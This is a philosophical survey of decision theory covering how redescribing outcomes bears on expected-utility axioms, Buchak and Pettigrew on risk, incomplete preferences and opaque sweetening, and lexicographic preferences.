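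In 1996, James Dreier tried to answer Broome without judging anyone's desires. He would ask Maurice whether he cares how staying at home compares with the alternative he turned down. If Maurice had just failed to notice that his preferences form a cycle, they are irrational, even if someone else could have had a good reason for the same choices. If he does care, he should prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering.

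Mamou objects that a reasonable person can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she does so because she becomes homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She always prefers skiing in the mountains to staying at home, so she doesn't have the preference that Dreier asks about. We could ask her instead whether Rome is worse when she could have stayed at home, and she would say yes. Mamou thinks the test then becomes too demanding, because people would have to consider every comparison of this kind before they could call themselves rational. This seems exaggerated, since Mauricette only has to say what bothers her about one option.

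Philip Pettit (1991) holds that people are moved by the properties of outcomes. An evening at the cinema may attract John because of the film and put him off because it would disappoint his mother. On this view, two outcomes differ if one has a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid and the other lacks it. Pettit concludes that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of people to identify those properties. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that his proposal differs much from Dreier's in practice, because the properties are the agent's reasons for her preferences. They also doubt that asking the agent will always reveal which properties matter to her. Someone who makes Allais's choices may say that she fears regret, but this doesn't tell us whether she distinguishes the ways of getting nothing as the theorist does.

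Weirich's defence goes further than Dreier's, because he takes utilities to measure how strongly the agent desires each outcome, whatever she chooses. Describing an outcome in more detail then doesn't let us pick a utility for it to fit her choices. Suppose Maurice's desires for home, Rome and mountaineering have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and looking like a coward subtracts 1. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering then has a utility of 3, which is still more than 2, so choosing to go mountaineering is a mistake. That choice would be justified only if looking like a coward subtracted more than 2.

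This answers the objection that the theory is empty, if we can find out how strong Maurice's desires are without inferring their strength from the choice we want to judge.

### Outcomes that nobody could be offered

Describing outcomes broadly also creates a problem for the representation theorems. The usual proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) also gives, requires the agent to compare every outcome, received for certain, with lotteries between the best and worst outcomes.

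The outcome "nothing, having refused a sure million" can't result from an act with no alternatives, because there would be no million to refuse. An agent could get it for certain by choosing nothing when the only other option is a million dollars. But to find its utility, we would have to let her compare it with a range of lotteries, and each of those choices would also have to include a sure million. She could never choose between this outcome and "nothing, with no sure million on offer", because a sure million can't be both on offer and not on offer in the same choice.

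The difficulty is worse for outcomes that include the act itself. Suppose we describe one outcome as "nothing, as a result of option B." A constant act would have to yield this outcome in every state. But option B usually pays a million dollars or more, so an act that always yields nothing is not option B, and its result is not the outcome we described.

How serious this is depends on what preferences are. If they are only dispositions to choose, the theorem assumes choices that nobody could face. If they are judgements about what is better, people can have preferences that they could never act on. A scientist may prefer winning a prize on merit to winning it through favouritism, though nobody could let her choose between the two, because if the jury asked her which she wanted, she would not be winning on merit. Dreier's question to Maurice is also about a preference he could not act on,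 since he could never face a choice between going mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) builds such comparisons into the theory. It defines an outcome as a list of what the agent decided, what each available decision would have led to, and some background facts. "She took B, B paid nothing, and A would have paid a million" is one such list, and a lottery can give it a probability of 1. Utility can depend on the whole list. If the agent is also indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the results that actually occur, the utility of a list depends only on its actual result. Defining outcomes this way removes the formal obstacle, but the agent still has to rank some lotteries that nobody could offer her.

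Jeffrey's theory needs no constant acts, but the preferences in Bolker's theorem don't fully determine the agent's probabilities. Mongin and Baccelli object that Bradley's formula for expected utility within this theory may fail when we replace one set of probabilities and desirabilities with another that fits the same preferences. James Joyce makes the probabilities unique by starting from two rankings of propositions, one by preference and one by how probable the agent considers them. Like Weirich, he therefore needs information about the agent beyond her preferences. Mongin and Baccelli see this as a break with the main tradition of decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce welcomes the break because he doesn't think the laws of rational belief depend on those of rational desire.

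### When can redescription rescue an axiom?

Baccelli and Mongin think that Broome, Dreier and Pettit miss the main problem when they propose their limits, because they accept each redescription as it stands. Many redescriptions are incomplete. In Allais's problem, for example, people usually add regret only to getting nothing with B. But an agent who takes A and sees one of tickets 2 to 11 drawn has missed $5 million, and should regret that too. People who redescribe outcomes also tend to save an axiom only by making it irrelevant, and to ignore existing theories of the feelings they mention. Baccelli and Mongin therefore propose to develop each redescription into a full theory and see whether it still protects the axiom.

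They begin with two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered a small and a medium piece of cake takes the small one, but when there is also a large piece, she takes the medium one. This violates a basic condition, that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The obvious explanation is that she is too polite to take the largest piece. If we call the medium piece "the largest" in the first case and "the second largest" in the second, the two sets no longer share that option, and the condition doesn't apply.

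Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura developed a general theory of choice under such rules of conduct. A rule forbids some options in each set, and the person chooses from the rest. Baccelli and Mongin consider this a real improvement but object that the choices still satisfy the condition only trivially, because the rule forbids the medium piece in the first case.

In Sen's other example, a woman would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than not go, but she stays away when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, because she learns something about him from the offer. Bossert treats "going for tea" as an option with two possible outcomes, tea in a home with cocaine and tea in a home without it. The offer rules out the second outcome, so the condition again holds only because it doesn't apply.

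This standard may be too strict. The politeness rule isn't empty, because it predicts choices beyond those we used to infer it. If the host adds an extra-large piece of cake, the guest may take the large one, but she should still leave the extra-large one. To test whether a redescription is empty, it seems better to ask whether it makes such predictions than whether the original axiom still rules anything out.

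Regret theories do worse on Allais's problem. When the same hundred tickets determine the outcomes of all four options, missing a million with D is as bad as missing it with B, so an agent who chooses A must also choose C.

In a theory that Baccelli and Mongin take from David Bell, disappointment grows with how far a result falls short of the option's own average payoff. This average is $1.39 million for B and $0.5 million for D, so getting nothing is more disappointing with B. Baccelli and Mongin then compare options by their worst results and report that this yields Allais's choices. By their own figures, however, it yields A and C, because the average payoff of C is only $0.11 million, so getting nothing is less disappointing with C than with D.

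Disappointment can still produce Allais's choices if the agent compares each result with the gamble's average payout. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and each result below the average loses a fifth of the square root of its shortfall in millions of dollars. A is then worth 1 and B 0.976, while C is worth 0.051 and D 0.073, so the agent prefers A to B and D to C.

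But these choices violate the sure-thing principle when outcomes are sums of money, because changing the prize on tickets 12 to 100 changes how disappointing it is to draw ticket 1. If outcomes include disappointment, the principle doesn't constrain these choices, since A and B no longer have the same outcome on any ticket. So disappointment can explain Allais's choices, but it doesn't show that the principle is right.

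Baccelli and Mongin are more favourable to redescription in Ellsberg's problem, though there we mainly have to describe the states more finely. In a version with three balls, ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 are each either black or yellow. We can then separate uncertainty about the colours from uncertainty about which ball someone draws. Second-order expected utility, which several economists developed in the 2000s, calculates a bet's expected utility for each possible combination of colours, applies a curved function to each result, and then averages. If the function is a square root, this is the same calculation that produced Ellsberg's choices when we valued a chance *p* of winning at √*p*. The sure-thing principle holds for each kind of uncertainty separately, but not for the two together, so accommodating Ellsberg's choices in this way still requires a change to expected-utility theory.

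Schwarz considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want to predict how people buy and sell, so they define utility over goods and sums of money. Choices influenced by politeness or disappointment then appear to violate the theory. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are, so they define utility over everything the agent cares about. Schwarz sees no reason to treat the economists' way of describing outcomes as the default and call the philosophers' way a redescription.

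People who reject expected utility also have to decide how finely to describe outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) show in *Risk writ large* that Buchak's rule gives a different result for Allais's problem if we replace each prize with the uncertain life that would follow it. So the need for a principle about how to describe outcomes isn't by itself a reason to prefer her theory to Weirich's.

### Pettigrew and Buchak on outcomes and acts

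In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argued that anyone who wants to redescribe her agents as expected-utility maximisers faces a dilemma. Without limits on the new utilities, almost any beliefs and desires fit the agent's preferences. With enough limits to prevent this, we can't assign the utilities consistently. Pettigrew replies with a method that accommodates every preference her theory allows. He attaches utility to pairs of an outcome and an act, and calculates it from the utility that the outcome would have if the agent received it for certain:

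$$u^*(x_i, f) = \frac{r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big) - r\big(P(\text{better than } x_i)\big)}{P(x_i)}\; u(x_i).$$

The fraction is the weight that Buchak's formula gives the outcome, divided by the outcome's probability. Buchak works through an example with *r*(*p*) = *p*²:

| | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Utility if received for certain | 3 | 5 | 6 |
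| Fraction | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility of the pair | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Multiplying each of the three numbers in the last row by its probability gives 1.53, 1.65 and 0.96, which add up to 4.14. Buchak's formula gives the same value, 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14.

This version of the theory is not empty, because the utility of every pair depends on the same utilities, probabilities and risk function. It therefore excludes everything that Buchak's axioms exclude, including Maurice's original cycle. It also avoids the inconsistency she had in mind, which arises when two outcomes are equally good. For example, the middle outcome might consist of two equally good prizes with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Their fractions are 1.2 and 0.9 if we rank the first prize below the second, but 1.0 and 1.3 if we rank it above. Pettigrew treats equally good prizes as one outcome, so both get 1.1. Buchak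 concedes that this solves the problem.

She also objected that decision theory is about choosing means to our ends, so utilities should attach to ends alone. Pettigrew answers that people may care about how an outcome comes about. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone would rather a firing squad killed a prisoner than kill him herself, although he dies either way. The comparison works for Nora, who minds having gambled even when she wins, but it is less convincing for Bob, who doesn't care how he came by his money.

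Buchak's main reply is about the utilities in the table, where the pair with the best outcome has the lowest utility. Pettigrew's explanation is that a cautious agent values the worst outcome more when it results from a gamble, because the gamble also gave her a chance of something better, and values the best outcome less because she was lucky to get it. But if the utilities measured how much she wanted each result, she would have to hope for the worst outcome over the best.

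Worse, the order of the pairs depends on where we put the zero of the original scale, which her preferences don't determine. Buchak subtracts 3 from each of the original utilities, and then 5:

| Original utilities (worst, middle, best) | Utilities of the pairs | Pairs from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | middle, best, worst |
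| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | best, middle, worst |

All three rows represent the same preferences among acts, yet the order of the pairs depends on which row we use, as if changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit could change which of two days was warmer. This happens because Pettigrew multiplies each utility by a different number, so shifting the scale affects the pairs unequally. If there is a fact about which pair the agent likes better, his numbers can't represent it. This is a problem even if utilities don't measure strengths of desire, since it concerns only their order.

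A defender of redescription could give up Pettigrew's multiplication and subtract the same amount from every outcome of the gamble, as Weirich does. The plain average of 3, 5 and 6 in the example is 4.8, so we subtract 0.66 from each utility to bring the value down to 4.14. The pairs then have utilities of 2.34, 4.34 and 5.34. If we first subtract 3 from the original utilities, the pairs have utilities of −0.66, 1.34 and 2.34, in the same order. This works for every gamble, because shifting the scale changes the plain average and Buchak's value equally, so the amount we subtract for risk stays the same. Her objection therefore defeats Pettigrew's way of assigning the utilities, but not redescription in general. However, the agent's preferences among acts fit both ways equally well, so we can prefer subtraction only if we think the order of the pairs means something.

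Pettigrew could instead deny that comparing his numbers for the three pairs means anything. The pairs all belong to one gamble, so nobody will ever have to choose between them, and only the average of the numbers affects what the agent does. This would avoid the objection, but the numbers would no longer represent anything the agent wants. Pettigrew would then have rewritten Buchak's formula as an average without showing that her agents have different desires from those she attributes to them.

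## What if some options cannot be ranked against each other?

Buchak and Pettigrew disagree about how to describe outcomes and combine them, but both assume an agent who can rank any two options. Suppose Ines has to choose between a career in the army and one as a priest. She knows everything that matters to her about both lives, and she prefers neither to the other. Describing the outcomes in more detail wouldn't help her, because the descriptions already include everything relevant.

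### The small-improvement test

We can test whether Ines is indifferent between the army and the priesthood by offering her a slightly higher army salary. If she found the two careers exactly equally good, any improvement to one would make her prefer it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this pair of careers, treats it as natural that she would still have no preference after the raise.

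Doody (2019) proves in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that no single utility function fits this pattern. If the army has utility *r*, the priesthood must also have utility *r*, because Ines prefers neither career. She prefers the better-paid army career to the ordinary one, so its utility must be higher than *r*. But then she would also prefer it to the priesthood, which contradicts what she told us.

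Ines violates one of two axioms, depending on how we describe her attitude. If she neither prefers one of the army and the priesthood to the other nor is indifferent between them, she violates Completeness. If we count every lack of preference as indifference, she violates Transitivity, because she is indifferent between the army and the priesthood, and between the priesthood and the better-paid army career, but not between the two army careers.

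The pattern also appears in low-stakes choices. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who can't decide between bowling and a picnic, and who doesn't feel obliged to go bowling on learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more. They also argue that completeness is too demanding for finite minds, because our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes. This argument is weaker, since a simple rule such as "more money is better" ranks infinitely many sums. The picnic example is hard to answer without claiming that the ten cents should have settled the choice.

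### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

Philosophers explain such cases in four ways. Epistemicists say that Ines either prefers one career or is exactly indifferent, but doesn't know which. Her problem is then ordinary uncertainty, which expected-utility theory can handle. If she thinks it 60% likely that the army is better for her by 4 units and 40% likely that the priesthood is better by 5, the army's expected advantage is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 units. Some hesitation is surely like this. But a person can keep hesitating even when she seems to have nothing left to learn about her own values.

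A second group thinks it is indeterminate what she prefers, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. A third holds that the two careers can't be compared. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that they can be compared and are "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

Chang defines these relations by the differences in value that we could reasonably assign to two options. If all the differences are positive, the first option is better, and if the only difference is zero, the options are equal. If we cannot reasonably assign any difference, even zero, the options are incomparable. In the remaining cases, for example when both +4 and −4 are reasonable, they are on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz starts from a set of permissible rankings, which may themselves have gaps. Two options are on a par if some permissible ranking puts the first higher and another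 puts the second higher, and they are incomparable if no permissible ranking compares them.

Parity in Chang's sense is a relation between the values of things. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody uses "ambivalence" for the corresponding state of mind, which does not require any belief about objective value. Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability alike, as most decision theorists do. Treating them alike is reasonable for a theory of choice, because both leave Ines without a preference.

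### From one utility function to a set

Suppose Ines cares about adventure and about service to others, and has no settled way of weighing them. We add a third career, teaching, and write down one utility function for each way of looking at her life:

| | Army | Army, better paid | Priesthood | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure first | 10 | 10.1 | 6 | 7 |
| Service first | 6 | 6.1 | 10 | 7 |
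| Average of the two | 8 | 8.1 | 8 | 7 |

She prefers one option to another when at least one function ranks it higher and neither ranks it lower. So she prefers the better-paid army career to the ordinary one and has no other preferences among the four.

Aumann proved in 1962 that preferences with gaps can still have a utility function in a weaker sense. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher expected utility, but a lottery with a higher expected utility isn't always preferred. The average in the last row is such a function. It fits Ines's one preference, but it also ranks the better-paid army career above the priesthood, and both the army and the priesthood above teaching, none of which she has told us. If we gave adventure a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the priesthood would score 6.8 and fall below teaching. Both functions fit her preference, but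 we can't tell from either one which of its rankings are hers.

The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok closes this gap by keeping the whole set of functions and counting only the comparisons on which they all agree, so we can read off both her preferences and her lack of them. It needs a stronger continuity axiom than Aumann's. Suppose that every mixture of *L* and *M*, however little of *L* it contains, is better than *N*. Aumann required only that *N* not be better than *M*. The stronger axiom requires that *M* be at least as good as *N*, which Aumann considered too much to require, as McCarthy and colleagues explain.

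The set is unique in a looser sense than a single utility function is. We can change the zero and unit of each function separately. We can also add the average row to the set without changing any of Ines's preferences, because whenever the first two functions rank a pair of lotteries the same way, so does their average. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, states more generally that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when adding all such rescalings and averages, and their limits, makes the sets identical.

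Dubra and colleagues asked whether their theorem still holds for lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, drawn from a collection of any size. Leonetti proves that it holds if the prizes in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails for every larger collection. McCarthy and colleagues found the same boundary in a more abstract setting and proposed an axiom, countable domination, that is enough to restore the theorem beyond it. Roughly, the axiom requires a numbered list of pairs of options such that every other difference in value is at most a finite multiple of the difference within some pair on the list. These limits don't affect Ines because she has only four careers to consider.

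More recent work examines how much of this structure we can get without lotteries. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) treats each preference as a favourable trade and considers every assignment of numbers on which no favourable trade is a loss. With finitely many options, each preference gives one inequality, and the admissible utility functions are the solutions to all these inequalities. A computer can find them by standard methods, and together they recover exactly the comparisons we put in and those that follow by transitivity. But the set of solutions is enormous, since for Ines's four careers the only condition is that the better-paid army career not score below the ordinary one. We could learn much more from her choices among lotteries.

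Aryal's construction also turns any cycle of preferences into indifference, so it can't represent people whose preferences are both incomplete and cyclic. Such people may be common, since Dembo and colleagues found incompleteness and intransitivity together in their 2026 data on unknown probabilities. They point out that theories with several utility functions give up completeness but keep transitivity, while theories of regret do the reverse. They write that a theory without either is coherent, but nobody has put it in a form based on Independence and tested it. For lotteries with known probabilities, Leonetti's last theorem seems to supply the mathematics. It keeps Independence, drops Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, and represents preferences by a family of *sets* of functions. One lottery is at least as good as another when each set contains at least one function that ranks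 it at least as high. Those functions may differ from one comparison to the next, so cycles can arise.

### Choosing with several utility functions

A set of utility functions tells Ines what she prefers, but she still has to choose something when she has no preference. Doody has an example with three desserts. Apple pie is the most delicious and the least healthy. Blueberries are the healthiest and the least delicious. A cantaloupe cake is slightly healthier than the pie and slightly more delicious than the blueberries. With invented numbers:

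| | A: apple pie | B: cake | C: blueberries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Health | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Taste ranks the desserts A over B over C, and health ranks them C over B over A. May she choose the cake?

Maximality, the rule Aumann suggested, permits an option unless she prefers some particular alternative to it. It permits the cake, because she doesn't prefer the pie, which is less healthy, or the blueberries, which don't taste as good. E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, permits an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it first. The pie ranks first on taste and the blueberries rank first on health, so however she resolves her ambivalence, she will think another option was better than the cake, and E-admissibility rules it out.

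That is a good reason to avoid this cake. If she tossed a coin to choose between the pie and the blueberries, she would average 5 on each function, which beats the cake's 2. Once she counts the toss among her options, maximality forbids the cake as well.

But suppose the cake scores 6 on both functions. It is now better than the toss on both and a sensible compromise, but E-admissibility still forbids it because it comes first on neither. If we add the average of the two functions to the set, the cake comes first on that one, with 6 against 5 for each of the other options, and the rule permits it. Adding the average changed none of her preferences, so E-admissibility can permit different choices for people with exactly the same preferences unless we require every set to contain the averages of its members. With that requirement, it seems to me the better rule, because it rejects the bad cake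 and accepts the good one even if there is no coin to toss.

A third rule excludes an option only if its highest value on any function is below another option's lowest. This is too lenient. The ordinary army career reaches 10 on one of Ines's functions and the better-paid one falls to 6.1 on the other, so the rule would let her turn down the extra pay and get nothing in return. Maximality and E-admissibility both forbid this in a single choice. Whether someone with gaps in her preferences could still lose the extra pay over several choices is a separate question.

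### A dollar in one of two boxes

The rules face a harder test in a puzzle from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. In Doody's version, you have no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either makes no difference to this. A fair coin has decided which voucher went into a large box and which into a regular one. You can't see inside. Someone then adds a dollar to the large box, and you may take one box:

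| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | skiing + $1 | beach + $1 |
| Regular box | beach | skiing |

Must you take the large box? Each box gives you an even chance of either holiday. So for every utility function *u* that respects your preferences,

$$EU(\text{large}) - EU(\text{regular}) = \tfrac12\big[u(\text{skiing}+\$1) - u(\text{skiing})\big] + \tfrac12\big[u(\text{beach}+\$1) - u(\text{beach})\big],$$

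which is positive, because you prefer each holiday with the dollar to the same holiday without it. All the functions agree, so E-admissibility, which Hare calls prospectism, requires you to take the large box, and so does maximality.

Yet you know that whichever way the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the large box to what is in the regular one. If you could look inside, you would be free to take either, so why should you be less free because you can't look? Bales and colleagues turn this into a principle, Competitiveness: you may choose an option if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Hare also formulated a rule, deferentialism, that allows you to take the regular box, because you may judge each state by whichever function favours the option most. Suppose one function values skiing at 10 and the beach at 6, another does the reverse,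 and the dollar adds 0.01. To assess the regular box, you judge heads by the function that favours the beach and tails by the one that favours skiing. The regular box then scores 10 and the large box 6.01.

Hare cautiously favors the view that you must take the dollar, and gives two arguments for it. The first is that the dollar is a reason to take the large box, and you have no reason to take the regular one instead, since anything you could mention, such as the chance to go skiing, applies equally to both. The second compares the puzzle to a case with only one box, which holds one of the two vouchers and which you can take with or without a dollar. There you obviously have to take the dollar. The possible results and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so if only these matter, you have to take the dollar in the original case too.

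Bales and colleagues challenge the argument from reasons with a case involving two boxes. Each contains a clothing voucher, one for suits and the other for casual clothes, and a coin toss determines which box has which. The right-hand box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, each box also contains a suit. Both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, so it seems you should take the right-hand box for the extra dollar. But on heads the left-hand box contains both a suit and the casual voucher, and you would much rather have this combination than anything else on offer. You should therefore take the left-hand box, which shows that we can't always add up reasons item by item. The case doesn't undermine Hare's conclusion about the holidays, because a dollar is worth about as much on a ski slope as on a beach. It doesn't undermine prospectism either, because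 the two clothing boxes offer different chances of whole combinations.

Bales and colleagues also object to the comparison with one box. If a die decides what is in the single box, with chances of 1/6 and 5/6, you still have to take the dollar. But if a die decides which holiday goes into which of two boxes, prospectism allows you to take either. They find this mismatch surprising. I don't, because the regular box now gives you a much better chance of one of the holidays, which is a reason to take it.

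Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue against the idea that you may defer to your better-informed self. Suppose one ticket pays a prize plus a dollar if a coin lands heads and only the prize if it lands tails, and another ticket does the reverse. You should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though you know you won't be once you learn how the coin landed. So some facts about what you would prefer with full information are no guide to what you should prefer without it, and we would need a special reason to defer to a *lack* of preference.

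They also argue directly that you must take the dollar. Add a third possible result, a week in bed with flu, and consider four gambles with equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | skiing | beach | flu |
| 2 | flu | beach | skiing |
| 3 | beach | flu | skiing |
| 4 | beach | skiing | flu |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the flu has swapped places with one of the holidays. Both holidays are better than the flu in every respect, so there is no difficulty in comparing them with it, and it shouldn't matter which of two equally likely states brings the flu and which brings the holiday. By the sure-thing principle, we can ignore the state whose result hasn't changed, so you should be indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by transitivity, between the first and the fourth. Those two have the same result in state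 3, so we can ignore that state as well. The remaining choice is between skiing in state 1 with the beach in state 2, and the reverse. So you should be indifferent between the regular box and the large box *before* anyone adds the dollar, and prefer the large box afterwards.

Someone who wants to take the regular box has to reject Transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or the claim about swapping a holiday with the flu. Many people reject the sure-thing principle because of Allais's choices, but their reason is that they care about the chance of a bad result. That chance is the same in all four gambles, so their reason doesn't apply here. Bader also argues, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), that we should go by the chances of better results even when some outcomes are not comparable.

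Doody accepts that Competitiveness lacks a good argument but thinks a weaker principle is enough to refute prospectism. Suppose you can either pay ten cents for the large box or roll a die for free, getting the regular box on one face and the large box on the other five. Either way you have an even chance of each holiday, but you keep 90 cents if you pay and only 83 cents on average if you roll. Paying therefore has higher expected utility on every utility function that values small sums by their amount. But with probability 5/6, rolling gets you the same box ten cents cheaper, and otherwise it gets you a holiday that you don't consider worse. Doody finds it implausible that it is irrational to choose an option that can't turn out worse and will probably turn out better.

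The principle has to be weak, because any stronger version leads to cycles. We can see this with three gambles, where *A* and *B* are the holidays and *A*+ is skiing with a dollar. In states 1, 2 and 3, gamble 1 gives *A*+, *B* and *A*; gamble 2 gives *A*, *A*+ and *B*; and gamble 3 gives *B*, *A* and *A*+. Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 in state 2, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 in state 3. In each comparison, you have no preference in the other two states. If you had to prefer whatever is sometimes better and never worse, you would prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, although all three offer the same prizes with the same chances. Doody avoids this by claiming only that such a choice is *permissible*. Francis and Gustafsson answer that Doody's reasons for permitting the choice are equally reasons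 for preferring it. I think they are right, and that the case for taking the dollar is stronger.

### When a lottery is better but none of its prizes is

Even if you must take the dollar, sets of utility functions have a consequence that is harder to accept. A coin toss between the army and the priesthood averages 8 on both of Ines's functions, so she prefers it to teaching, which scores 7. But she prefers neither the army nor the priesthood to teaching, so whichever way the coin lands, she ends up with a career she doesn't prefer to the one she gave up.

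Harvey Lederman makes this problem precise in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) with a principle that the toss violates, called Negative Dominance. If you prefer one lottery to another, the principle says, you must prefer at least one prize in the first to at least one prize in the second. For complete preferences this is trivial, since it forbids only preferring a lottery whose best prize is no better than the other's worst. The principle also allows taking the dollar in Hare's puzzle, because you prefer skiing with a dollar to skiing without one.

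*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who collects both. She would happily swap one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has no preference between keeping her present collection and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles, or between keeping it and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each additional matchstick, at least in small numbers, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two trades she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. Should she prefer the toss to keeping what she has?

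One could reply that she shouldn't, because averages are misleading when marbles come only at the expense of matchsticks. Lederman's main result shows that this reply is not enough. It uses averages only for games in which one kind of object varies, and gets the rest from Independence. Let (4, −2) stand for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, and let all the prizes in a game be equally likely:

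| Step | Prizes | Compared with keeping what she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (−4, 0) | equally good |
| 2 | (0, 4), (0, −4) | equally good |
| 3 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | equally good |
| 4 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | better |
| 5 | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | better |

Steps 1 and 2 hold because Mira is neutral about risk within each kind. Step 3 mixes the two games, so it follows by Independence. In step 4 we improve two of the prizes by adding four marbles to one and four matchsticks to the other. In step 5 we pair the prizes differently. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) varies only in marbles and is as good as (4, −2), and an even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). We can make both replacements by Independence. Mira must therefore prefer the coin toss to her present collection, although she prefers neither of its prizes to that collection, and this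 violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman shows that the proof still works if extra marbles matter less and less to Mira, provided that she finds each game with one kind of object exactly as good as some definite number of those objects. The proof does require her indecision to run in both directions, so that she can't rank a gain in marbles against a loss of matchsticks, or a gain in matchsticks against a loss of marbles. Given these assumptions, we have to give up Independence, Negative Dominance, or the idea that such gaps in preference are rational.

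People who use sets of utility functions have in effect given up Negative Dominance, at least for agents like Mira. Lederman explores weakening Independence instead, and proves that such a theory is consistent. In this theory, a lottery is worth the average value of its prizes only if the agent can rank all its prizes against each other, which excludes Mira's coin toss. The theory still requires her to prefer better chances of better prizes. She would take the dollar in Hare's puzzle but need not prefer the toss to what she has.

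The theory is less developed than its rival. Lederman has found no simple formula for it, and it violates Independence at two points in the table when one violation would be enough. The game in step 3 is no longer as good as what Mira has, and the toss in step 5 is no longer as good as the game in step 4. We also can't justify these violations as we might justify Allais's, where mixing two lotteries with a third can remove the certainty of a good result. Mira doesn't care about certainty, so the theory needs a new explanation of why mixing should matter to her.

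Francis and Gustafsson would rather give up Negative Dominance. In their example, you can take a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or toss a coin to get either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You value money and holidays linearly. The coin toss gives you $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the definite offer is better in both respects. It seems reasonable to prefer it to the coin toss, even if you couldn't say whether you prefer it to either of the other packages. They object that Negative Dominance makes a fetish of overall rankings, when what you care about is money and time.

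This is a good answer for someone who cares only about how much of each good she gets. Lederman's complaint that averages ignore how the goods are distributed matters only if Mira minds ending up with a lopsided collection. If she does, she also values balance, and adding four marbles may not improve a prize if it also takes away four matchsticks' worth of balance, so step 4 no longer follows. If she doesn't, the toss gives her, on average, more of both things she wants, and I don't think preferring it is baseless.

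## What if some goods outrank others absolutely, or have no finite value?

Mira can't say whether four marbles make up for two matchsticks. Someone who is certain that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death may have no such trouble comparing headaches with deaths. She can rank any two outcomes: the one with fewer deaths is better, and headaches count only if the deaths are equal. Philosophers say that she gives lives lexical priority. John Rawls coined the term, which refers to the way dictionaries order words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) finds such priorities in many ethical theories, for example in Kant's apparent view that one may never lie, even to protect others from harm.

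### Why two continuous quantities are too many

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive ranking may have no ordinal utility function if there are infinitely many options. Suppose a woman cares first about how long she lives and, only between lives of equal length, about how much wine she drinks. Both quantities can take any positive value, and we write (*a*, 2) for a life of *a* years with two litres of wine. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof that no function *u* represents her ranking:

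1. She prefers (*a*, 2) to (*a*, 1), so *u*(*a*, 2) is greater than *u*(*a*, 1). Every length of life *a* therefore has its own interval of numbers, which runs from *u*(*a*, 1) to *u*(*a*, 2).
2. If *b* is longer than *a*, she prefers (*b*, 1) to (*a*, 2). The interval for *b* therefore lies entirely above the interval for *a*, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. If we pick one from each, different lengths of life get different fractions.
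4. But we can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and we can't do this with all the possible lengths of life. There aren't enough fractions, so *u* can't exist.

Shi, Wang and Zhang, in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, prove exactly when a lexicographic ranking has a utility function. At most one of the quantities may have uncountably many possible levels, and it must be the least important one. Deaths and headaches come in whole numbers, so they meet this condition. In one assignment that Smith mentions, one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on, and a death has −2. No number of headaches brings the total down to −2.

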